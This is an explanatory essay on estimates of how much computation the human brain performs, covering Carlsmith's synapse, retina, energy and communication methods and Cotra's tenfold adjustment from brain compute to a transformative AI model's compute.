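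Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same upper limit he used for a synapse's ordinary signaling. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels. Since there are many more ion channels than synapses, learning could then require far more compute. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method, but he doesn't accept that ignorance about it is itself a reason to expect it to require a lot of compute.

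The budgets for synapses, firing decisions and learning have about the same range, and adding them together changes the total by a factor of three at most. Carlsmith says he didn't derive the three ranges independently, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident in them. He started with one FLOP per spike and noted that two more orders of magnitude would cover most of the complications he had found.

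### How much happens in the dendrites

Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but they can also produce spikes of their own, especially when neighbouring synapses receive input at about the same time. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on what is happening at others nearby, which simple neuron models leave out by treating dendrites as wires. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites fired five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, which suggests that the dendritic ones are useful for something.

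Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that this needn't add much computation, because a dendrite is a tree. If each addition takes one FLOP and each firing decision takes ten, a neuron that simply sums 1,000 inputs and then fires or doesn't uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, and each branch sums 100 of them and performs a similar ten-FLOP operation before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so the total could grow at most about elevenfold.

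Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in the argument. It counts all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas the main calculation counts only synapses that receive a spike. If most synapses are silent but every branch must be checked each millisecond, the branches account for most of the computation, and a hundred of them per neuron could raise the estimate a hundredfold. But a model may need few branches. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network, with one layer for the branches and one for the cell body, explained 94% of the variance in a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, while a single-layer network already explained 82%.

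Beniaguev's 2023 thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, provides evidence for a much higher compute requirement. Its first chapter is a study he published in 2021 with Idan Segev and Michael London. They sent random patterns of input spikes to a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, recorded its output, and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. In a trial run with a much simpler model neuron, which sums its inputs and lets the sum leak away, a network with a single hidden unit was enough to match the neuron's output. The pyramidal neuron required a network five to eight layers deep.

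They traced most of this complexity to NMDA receptors, which are channels that respond to both neurotransmitter and the local voltage in the dendrite. When they removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer could match the neuron.

Carlsmith used an early version of the study to estimate how much compute such a network needs. The network has seven layers with 128 channels each. Its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each channel, which takes 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers take another 3.4 million of each. Rounded up, the total is ten million of each per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. Beniaguev told Carlsmith that this estimate looked about right. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times Cotra's figure.

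This may overstate what the brain requires. The experimenters wanted each spike predicted to the millisecond, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system itself can perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing the neuron directly by teaching a living one a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

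The size of Beniaguev's network was also only an upper bound, since a better design might need fewer parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a design. Beniaguev's network, with about ten million parameters, reprocesses the recent inputs at every step. The newer model keeps a running summary of past inputs in memory variables that fade at different speeds. With about 20 of these variables and about 53,000 parameters, it matched the same simulated neuron to the accuracy that Beniaguev had set as a standard. A variant that first adds up neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, needed only 8,000 parameters.

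A parameter count can be roughly converted to FLOP/s. Beniaguev's network uses each parameter about once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. If the same holds for the variant with 8,000 parameters, it needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, and 10^11 copies would need about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about a thousand times less than the earlier estimate, but still above Carlsmith's range.

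Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and most of those are granule cells with comparatively few synapses. The cortex has only 10 to 20 billion neurons. If only cortical neurons need the compute-intensive model, the total is 1.6 to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range. The best-known evidence for hidden complexity in neurons once suggested 10^21 FLOP/s but may now suggest an estimate nearer 10^17, which would still be about two hundred times Cotra's central figure.

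The compact model makes it easier to study the separate question of whether the brain's abilities depend on this complexity. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes experiments with networks of these model neurons, in which researchers vary the number of memory variables in each neuron separately from the number of neurons. Experiments like these could help show whether a complex neuron does anything that a group of simple ones couldn't do with less computation.

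### Dettmers's 10^21

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had arrived at almost the same total in 2015 by multiplication alone. He put the brain at about 10^21 FLOP/s, considered that an underestimate, and concluded that a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence runs away from human control or understanding, was unlikely this century. His calculation was:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10^21

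The first number is the number of neurons, and 200 is the number of time steps per second. The first bracket covers 10,000 synapses per neuron, each with five time steps of history. The second covers the dendrite branches, also with five time steps of history.

In 2021, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made much the same point as Amodei, objecting that the brackets shouldn't be multiplied together. Multiplying them requires a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses aren't on the branch in question. A distant synapse can affect a branch only through the tree, so a program could first add up the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches. The amount of computation would then grow with the number of synapses plus the number of branches, rather than with their product.

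Byrnes made a similar objection to the treatment of time. Dettmers paired each of a synapse's last five time steps with each of a branch's last five, a factor of 25. A program could instead store the neuron's current state and update it at every step, as Spieler and colleagues later did with their memory variables. Most synapses also haven't received a spike in the last few hundred milliseconds, which saves roughly another factor of ten. Byrnes's total was roughly 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's.

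Dividing 10^21 by 50,000 gives 2 × 10^16, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat that as his estimate of the brain's computation. He was arguing against one calculation and deferred to Carlsmith for an actual estimate. His objection doesn't rule out 10^21 either, since neurons could need that much computation for reasons Dettmers didn't include. But it does mean that Dettmers's estimate and Beniaguev's network don't confirm each other, even though they give nearly the same number.

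### Glia, chemical signals and gap junctions

The brain also signals in ways that don't involve ordinary synapses. Many of these clearly matter to how the brain works, but they affect the estimate only if they would take about as much computation as the synapses and neurons already counted.

Some of the brain's other cells, called glia, also seem to process information, though biologists long thought they did little except support neurons. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes track evidence that the fish's efforts are failing, and then change its behaviour. Better counts have found about one glial cell per neuron, rather than the ten that textbooks used to give. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including them all would at most double the total. One study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which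 makes it less likely that glia do most of the brain's information processing. Comparing individual cells may somewhat understate the role of glia, however, because a single human astrocyte may influence around two million synapses.

Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the space between cells and affect whole groups of them. These chemicals can change how a circuit responds, but they act slowly and carry the same signal to many cells at once. Releasing a single packet of neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, may take several hundred spikes. Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig called peptides "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. A program could represent such a signal with a number that many model neurons share and that seldom needs updating, which takes little computation.

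Gap junctions, which are channels that join two neurons directly, are harder to dismiss. Electric current flows through them in a fraction of a millisecond, without waiting for a spike. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, told Carlsmith that one could model a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, a gap junction would then need as much compute as a thousand synapses that each receive one spike per second. Gap junctions would therefore add little to the total only if they were more than a thousand times rarer than synapses. Neuroscientists do consider them much rarer, but Carlsmith's view that they add little rests mainly on his impression that experts assign them a minor role, not on a count.

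### Where the burden of proof lies

The count could also be too high. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may use many of them to represent a single quantity that a computer could store as one number. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons stays within a space of about ten dimensions. A program that could work with those ten or so quantities directly might need far fewer FLOP than one that follows every spike. Carlsmith put this possibility at the top of his list for further investigation.

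Counting parts can greatly overestimate a system's computing speed. Assuming one FLOP for each of the V100 chip's 2 × 10^10 transistors at each of its 10^9 clock ticks per second gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times its real speed. Synapses may be the right parts to count in a brain, or counting them may produce a similar overestimate.

The experts whom Carlsmith interviewed disagreed about this partly because they started from different assumptions. Some took the simple models that have had some success and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary. Others took the full complexity of the biology as given and wanted evidence that anyone could safely leave some of it out. The available data can't satisfy either side. Researchers can't record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, and in most parts of the brain they don't know what task a circuit performs, so they can't check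 whether a simplified model still performs it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. (He didn't think a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle.)

Carlsmith lists many ways in which 10^17 could be too low, but they are correlated. If synapses perform some elaborate computation that no simple model can capture, dendrites probably do too, and experts who favour simple models tend to favour them throughout. This makes the estimate less likely to be too low than if the possibilities were independent. But if it is too low, several factors are probably wrong together, and the error could be much larger than a factor of ten.

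## Estimates from circuits, energy and communication

Carlsmith also tried three other methods, because synapses may be the wrong thing to count. The functional method takes a task that both a computer and a part of the brain can do, and scales the computer's FLOP/s up to the whole brain. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from the signal traffic between neurons. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith says he puts most weight on counting spikes at synapses, which gave him 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The other methods matter mainly as possible reasons to adjust that range.

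### Scaling up from the retina

If a program needs 10^12 FLOP/s to do the same job as a thousandth of the brain, the functional method gives an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Moravec used this method when he put the retina at 10^9 calculations per second and multiplied by 100,000 to get a figure for the whole brain.

The multiplier depends on the quantity used for scaling. According to Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and uses about 4,000 times as much energy. Even the ratio of weights is uncertain, because Moravec puts the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams. Moravec scaled by volume, but Sandberg objected that tissues differ in structure and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith uses the whole range of multipliers, from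 10^3 to 10^6, which turns Moravec's figure for the retina into 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output start from 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, and the same multipliers give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. But the starting figure depends heavily on how a network for a small patch is extended to the whole retina. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues published a network that predicts the firing of a salamander's retinal cells from a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. Predicting a single output cell takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Nearly all of this goes into processing the image, so the network can predict more cells with little extra computation. Carlsmith assumes that one network could predict 2,500 cells, which comes to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for the million output cells of a human retina.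 If each network predicted only ten cells, as in a typical experiment, the estimate for the retina would be 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith treats these networks as weak evidence that his main range is too low. Estimates based on them could also be too low, because the rest of the brain changes more with experience than the retina does and has more feedback between its cells. But nobody had yet shown that the networks needed to be so large.

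### Images, speech and translation

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, can be compared with image-recognition programs. EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. On a standard test, its five best guesses include the right label 95% of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The salamander network uses twice as much on one small grey patch, even though the classifier handles larger colour images and does much more than detect edges. This suggests that the retinal network is larger than it needs to be.

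There is some evidence that classifiers and the visual cortex process images in similar ways. Cadena and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing. They reported in 2019 that features from a network trained to classify images explained about 52% of the explainable variation in the neurons' firing, compared with about 50% for a network they trained directly on the recordings.

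To scale up from an image classifier to a whole brain, Carlsmith estimates what share of the brain's capacity goes into classifying images and how much more computation the network would need to match people fully. He calls both inputs "very made-up". For a middle estimate, he assumes the task takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. Since the visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, that is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. He also assumes the network would need 100 times more computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the share of the brain used gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His lowest and highest assumptions give a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

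These estimates are hard to improve because it's doubtful that the classifier and the cortex do the same job. People can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, as well as individual objects such as a particular mug. When researchers tested image-recognition networks on ObjectNet, a set of real-world photographs that controls for common biases, performance fell by 40 to 45%, though by 2020 a larger network had recovered much of the loss. The estimates also depend on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and identifies several objects in an image, uses about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2.

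The visual cortex also does things that have little to do with labelling images. In mice, V1 neurons respond to the animal's own movements, and their response to the same sight changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. The share of the cortex's work that a classifier covers may therefore not be well defined. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. If the share is undefined, choosing a cautious figure such as "at least a millionth" doesn't solve the problem.

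Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, used a similar method in 2019. He argued that a machine running at one petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) probably has at least ten times the processing power of a human brain. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, one of his examples, could transcribe speech about as accurately as people while using roughly 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler judged that the equivalent task takes more than 0.1% of the brain's capacity, which puts the whole brain below 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence per second. He assigned translation 1% of the brain's capacity, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

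Drexler's conclusion would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less, at most a tenth of Cotra's figure. His argument has the same weakness as the comparison with image classifiers, because someone who transcribes a sentence usually also understands it and may remember it later. If much of the brain activity he counted serves understanding and memory, the program matches a smaller share of the brain than he assumed, and the estimate for the brain should be higher. But the correction would have to be very large for the speech example to give 10^15 FLOP/s, since transcription would have to account for only a millionth of the brain's capacity.

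The functional method has problems, but it measures programs that people have built. Carlsmith considers it especially relevant to how much computation the first AI systems with human abilities will use. In 2020, its main limitation was that the available programs did narrow tasks, but today's language models cover a much wider range.

### What 20 watts allow

Physics limits how much any computer can do, but some of the limits are too loose to be useful. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Carlsmith used a tighter limit, Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy a computer must release as heat when it erases a bit.

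A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves only one possibility. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total disorder of the computer and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses. They gain it as heat. The minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The brain runs at about 310 kelvins, so the minimum is:

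1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Dividing this by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit gives about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes into keeping cells alive, but excluding that would barely change a figure this rough.

This is a limit on erasures, and converting it to a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary FLOP takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so the computer erases at least 8 bits unless it saves one of the inputs. At that rate, 20 watts would support about 10^21 FLOP/s. Present multiplier circuits also erase their intermediate results, about 500 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s. If each FLOP erased only one bit, the limit would be 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

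However, the brain may not compute with anything like FLOPs, and a calculation can require a lot of arithmetic without erasing any information. For example, the product of two prime numbers determines which primes were multiplied, so recovering them loses no information. Yet factoring one such product of about 800 bits took about 900 years of processor time. In theory, a computer can carry out any calculation with very few erasures by keeping enough information to run its steps backwards. If the brain worked this way, Landauer's principle wouldn't limit the FLOP/s needed to match it.

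The ceiling therefore holds only if a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, or uses at least as much energy as erasing one would, and if a single FLOP is enough to reproduce the operation. Two physicists Carlsmith consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, expected this to be true. Riedel pointed out that perception discards a lot of information. When a rock flies at your head, for example, your brain has to reduce the light of trillions of photons to a decision about which way to dodge. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought that some processes in the brain might come close to avoiding it too, but he saw no sign of anything in biology like what engineers in his field attempt.

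Carlsmith finds the evidence from the brain's energy use more convincing. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, and each molecule releases about 36 times the minimum. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, so if it needs at least one for the equivalent of a FLOP, it can perform at most about 10^20 FLOP/s. Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten, which would lower the limit to 2 × 10^19.

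The V100 chip runs at 10^14 FLOP/s on 300 watts, which scales down to about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts. A brain equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s would therefore be about 150 times as energy-efficient as the chip, and one equivalent to 10^21 FLOP/s would be about 150 million times as efficient. Neither is physically impossible, but the second would be surprising for an organ that spends so much energy on each spike.

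These arguments go directly from energy to FLOP/s, so they depend little on Landauer's principle. Carlsmith acknowledges this and doesn't regard 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s as a firm physical limit. Even if it were, it would be too high to exclude the 10^21 FLOP/s calculated by Dettmers and implied by Beniaguev's original network. The ceiling based on ATP would exclude both estimates.

### Traffic between neurons

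Computers also have to move data. A processor that can't get data quickly enough sits idle, so designers try to balance communication speed with computation speed. If evolution produced a similar balance in the brain, the traffic between neurons might indicate how much computation the brain does.

AI Impacts measured this traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer benchmark in which a computer searches a large random network of points and links. The score is the number of links it follows per second. AI Impacts treated neurons as the points and synapses as the links, so each spike arriving at a synapse counts as following one link. This gave 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

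AI Impacts calculated the TEPS figure by multiplying its range for the number of synapses by its range for the firing rate. This estimate is therefore not fully independent of Carlsmith's main method, which also counts spikes at synapses. It assigns 500 to 600 FLOP to each spike, whereas Carlsmith's method assigns 1 to 100. The higher range comes from the design of supercomputers rather than from neuroscience.

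Christiano compared the brain with a single V100. He estimated that a spike carries about 10 bits and that the brain moves roughly 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. The chip can move about 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. The V100 communicates faster than the brain, so one might guess that it also computes at least as fast, which would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

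Comparing memory instead gives a different answer. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. Matching that capacity would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would run at 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The balance between communication and computation has also shifted as chips have developed, so a new generation of chips would alter the estimate even though the brain is the same. Carlsmith did not examine these estimates closely and gives them little weight.

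### Comparing the results

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the brain | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | Enough, if simple models of neurons suffice |
| Functional | Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 | Enough, if he included the work that matters |
| Functional | Networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 | Enough, but perhaps far too much |
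| Functional | Image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Enough, if the assumed share of the brain is right |
| Functional | Drexler's speech and translation examples | 10^12 to 10^13 | Enough, if the assumed share of the brain is right |
| Limit | 8-bit FLOPs on present circuits | 10^19 | Ceiling, if the brain's operations resemble FLOPs |
| Limit | One ATP molecule per FLOP | 10^20 | Ceiling |
| Limit | 8 erased bits per FLOP | 10^21 | Ceiling, if the brain's operations resemble FLOPs |
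| Limit | One erased bit per FLOP | 7 × 10^21 | Ceiling |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10^14 or less | Guess by analogy |
| Communication | TEPS | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Guess by analogy |

None of these methods gives a lower bound, because a more efficient program might need less compute. The mechanistic method gives the best central estimate because its inputs are at least partly measurable. The limit method is most useful for judging extreme estimates, such as those based on detailed models of single neurons.

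The limit method also depends least on the synapse count, since its main inputs are the brain's power and temperature. The functional method can avoid counting synapses too, but it requires guessing how much of the brain does a given job. The close match between the image-classifier range and the mechanistic range therefore means little, and Carlsmith takes it only as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. An estimate well above 10^17 FLOP/s would require assuming that a model of just 1% of V1 needs about a thousand times as much computation as the classifier.

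The methods also rely on some of the same people's judgement. Amodei suggested arguments behind both the mechanistic and functional methods, and Christiano contributed to the estimates from energy and communication. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but did not try to make them a representative sample, and he thinks the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to lower numbers. If so, this bias would affect several methods at once.

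### From Carlsmith's verdict to Cotra's 10^15

Taking all the methods together, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. In an appendix to his report for Open Philanthropy, he gives finer probabilities for the minimum computation needed to run a narrower class of models. These perform the brain's tasks and have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

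| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| Above 10^21 | 5% |

These probabilities give only a 45% chance that 10^15 is enough. The overall conclusion that 10^15 is "more likely than not" enough allows any program that does the brain's tasks, including one that replaces thousands of neurons with a few numbers. The appendix rules out that kind of shortcut, so its model should need more computation. Carlsmith puts the appendix's median at around 10^15, and the rounded probabilities in the table are consistent with a value slightly above that.

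The distribution is also very wide. Carlsmith gives a 25% chance that the model needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s, a hundred times Cotra's figure. He says his probabilities kept shifting even in the final stages of the project.

Cotra drew on this analysis, and her central estimate of 10^15 agrees with Carlsmith's median. But when she explained the number to Filan, she relied on the simple synapse count. The estimates from circuits, energy and communication make 10^15 a reasonable centre for her distribution, but 10^14 or 10^16 would fit them almost as well.

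## From the brain to an AI model: the factor of ten

Even if matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, an AI model that transforms the economy might need less, because it could have fewer jobs to do than a brain. It might also need more, because people might design it less well than evolution designed the brain. Cotra allowed for both possibilities and arrived at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The two adjustments partly cancel out, so the brain figure changes only by what Cotra calls a "relatively modest constant factor" in Part 3 of her report.

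### Fewer jobs, worse designs

In the interview with Filan, Cotra started by imagining a virtual human, a program that could do a remote employee's work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She believed such a program would be enough to transform the economy, but that a somewhat less capable model, better than people at some tasks and unable to do others, might also be enough. If engineers designed neural networks as well as evolution designed brains, she thought this lower capability might reduce the compute needed by one order of magnitude, to 10^14 FLOP per subjective second.

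The saving is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it's hard to check by listing the parts of the brain that an office worker could do without. The cerebellum, an obvious candidate, has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but most of them have few synapses, so leaving them out would reduce an estimate based on synapses by much less.

The other adjustment is larger. Cotra told Filan that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts. Filan found this strange, since people are much smarter than random nature. Cotra answered that evolution had billions of years, while only a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras, for about a century. She also expected human designs to keep improving, so her estimate applies to a model that would have to be trained in 2020.

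Multiplying the three numbers gives the model figure:

10^15 × 1/10 × 100 = 10^16

Without the saving, the model figure would be 10^17. Without the penalty for human design, it would be 10^14.

### Kidneys, leaves, eyes and chips

The evidence for the penalty includes a table comparing evolved and designed systems, which Scott Alexander discussed in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review, *Biological Anchors*. An index of the blog lists it as "Paul's table", after Paul Christiano.

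| Human design | Natural counterpart | What the comparison measures | Orders of magnitude by which the human design is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | 3 |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 1 to 2 |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | −1 (the panel is better) |
| Solar panel | Water plant | Time to repay the energy spent on building it | 4 |
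| Plant that turns electricity into fuel | Liver storing fat | Time to repay the energy spent on building it | 2 |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Performance for a given power | 3 to 4 |
| Moving machine | Moving animal | Energy used | 2 |
| V100 chip | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1 to 2 |
| V100 chip | Brain | Energy spent on building it | 4 |

Most of these numbers come from quick estimates. For example, a dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about ten hours a week, an average of roughly 170 watts. Christiano guessed that the kidneys use about half a watt, based on their share of body weight. The machine uses about 340 times as much energy to do the same work, rounded up to three orders of magnitude in the table.

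Solar panels convert about ten times as much of the sunlight that reaches them as leaves do, but they take roughly ten thousand times as long to repay what went into making them. At a price of $1 per watt of capacity and five cents per kilowatt-hour, a panel has to run for 20,000 hours to repay its cost. With five hours of strong sun a day, that takes 4,000 days, while the fastest-growing water plants double their mass in about half a day. This calculation counts a panel's whole price, including wages and profits, as energy. Christiano thought such conversions might make evolution look up to ten times better than it should.

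He compared the eye with a camera sensor from 2003 that drew about ten times as much power, had a tenth of the temporal resolution, and was a hundred times less precise. Multiplied together, these differences give a factor of 10,000. He thought this overstated the eye's advantage a little, partly because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of its field of view, and settled on three to four orders of magnitude. Cotra told Filan that eyes are also smaller than cameras and take far less energy to grow than cameras take to manufacture.

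The chip comparison seems the most relevant, but it relies on an estimate of the brain's compute. Christiano credited the V100 with 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 300 watts and the brain with 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, which makes the brain 300 times as efficient. He reduced this to about 30, partly because the brain might run at only 10^14 FLOP/s. The penalty for human design therefore depends partly on the same brain figure that Cotra then multiplies by it. If the brain figure is ten times too high, so is the chip's estimated disadvantage.

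The other problem is that FLOP/s per watt measures how much electricity a computation takes, whereas the model figure measures how much computation a model needs. A chip that was twice as efficient would halve the electricity needed to run the same model without changing the number of FLOP. The V100, like the dialysis machine, is relevant only by analogy. If engineers fall about a hundredfold short of evolution in other fields, they may fall equally short in how efficiently their neural networks use computation.

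The size of the penalty also depends on which comparisons are included. The midpoints of the nine ranges average 2.3 orders of magnitude. The six comparisons that measure performance in use average about 1.8, and the three that measure the cost of building average 3.3. The first group seems the better guide, because the model figure covers the computation for running a model. The nearest equivalent of building it is training, which Cotra estimates separately. If the penalty is 1.8 orders of magnitude and the saving takes away one, the model figure would be about 6 × 10^15, close to Cotra's.

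Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers escape, as Gavin Taylor pointed out in a 2020 comment on the research proposal *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions*. Unlike a dialysis machine, for example, a kidney has to grow inside an embryo and repair itself. The engineers in Christiano's table escaped such constraints and still came out behind in eight of the nine comparisons, which weakens the case that escaping them will make it easier for AI designers to catch up with evolution.

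### Two orders of magnitude or two and a half

Published accounts of the penalty differ slightly. Cotra told Filan it was "a couple" of orders of magnitude. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander relays a comment in which a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, quotes Cotra's estimate as "~2.5 OOM worse", plus or minus one. Subtracting one order of magnitude from 2.5 leaves 1.5, which would make the model figure about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s rather than 10^16.

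Rounding could account for a factor of three, but other evidence may also have lowered the estimate. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power. She judged that DeepMind's StarCraft player used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. Taken alone, this suggests no penalty. Alexander had no idea what the comparison meant, since the bee and the program do such different things. It is very subjective, but it does concern machine learning as it stood around 2020.

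The wording of Part 3 supports this explanation, because Cotra attributes the adjustment there to "qualitative considerations" about how sophisticated network architectures seemed in 2020. Most likely, the 2.5 summarises the comparisons between evolved and human designs, while the tenfold increase is her overall judgement.

Six of the nine midpoints in Christiano's table fall within the range of 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude (2.5 plus or minus one). After the tenfold reduction, the model would need between 3 and 300 times the compute estimated for the brain.

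Uncertainty about the adjustment adds little to the uncertainty about the brain. Suppose the brain figure could be wrong by two orders of magnitude in either direction and the adjustment by one. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, and the combined uncertainty is the square root of 2² + 1², or about 2.2 orders of magnitude. The adjustment therefore shifts the centre of Cotra's distribution more than it widens the distribution.

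### Would the answer have been the same in 2000?

Schneider-Joseph made his objection in response to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast. The penalty should measure how far the machine learning of 2020 lagged behind the brain. But most of the comparisons have little to do with machine learning, and he argued that they would have given a very similar estimate twenty years earlier or later. If so, they can't show how good the algorithms of 2020 were. Alexander found the point interesting and asked his readers whether everyone had missed it.

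The claim about timing is mostly right. Kidneys and leaves stay the same, and progress in dialysis is not evidence about neural networks. The chips are an exception. Christiano noted that a Celeron processor in 2000 delivered 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s on 20 watts, and he put the improvement between then and the V100 at three to four orders of magnitude. But if both chip comparisons had been 3.5 orders of magnitude worse in 2000, the average of all nine comparisons would have been only about 0.8 orders of magnitude higher, which is less than the uncertainty Cotra already allowed. That difference would have come from hardware, so it wouldn't have been evidence about algorithms either.

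A defender of the penalty could reply that if human designs usually fall two orders of magnitude short of evolution's, the same gap is a reasonable starting guess for any technology we know little about, even one outside the sample. AI Impacts planned to collect data for this kind of inference, and said in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* that it would rely more heavily on patterns that were more consistent across design problems. Christiano's results range from ten times better to ten thousand times worse, so by that standard the pattern deserves only moderate weight.

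The base rate also doesn't account for a technology's maturity. Every technology starts out far behind nature, and some eventually overtake it, so the penalty depends on when it is measured. AI Impacts wanted to ask how long engineers take to find a more efficient solution after first matching nature's performance, which would help to estimate the penalty at a given stage. A single number for all technologies doesn't reflect how far along neural networks were in 2020.

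Cotra's own forecast makes the problem more serious. She assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed for training every two to three years, which reduces it by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over two decades. But someone who applied her method in 2000 and again in 2040, with the same penalty and the same rule for calculating training computation from model size, would get the same training requirement both times, which contradicts her assumption. So either the penalty or the rule would have to change over time, and comparisons with kidneys and leaves can't show how fast the penalty should shrink.

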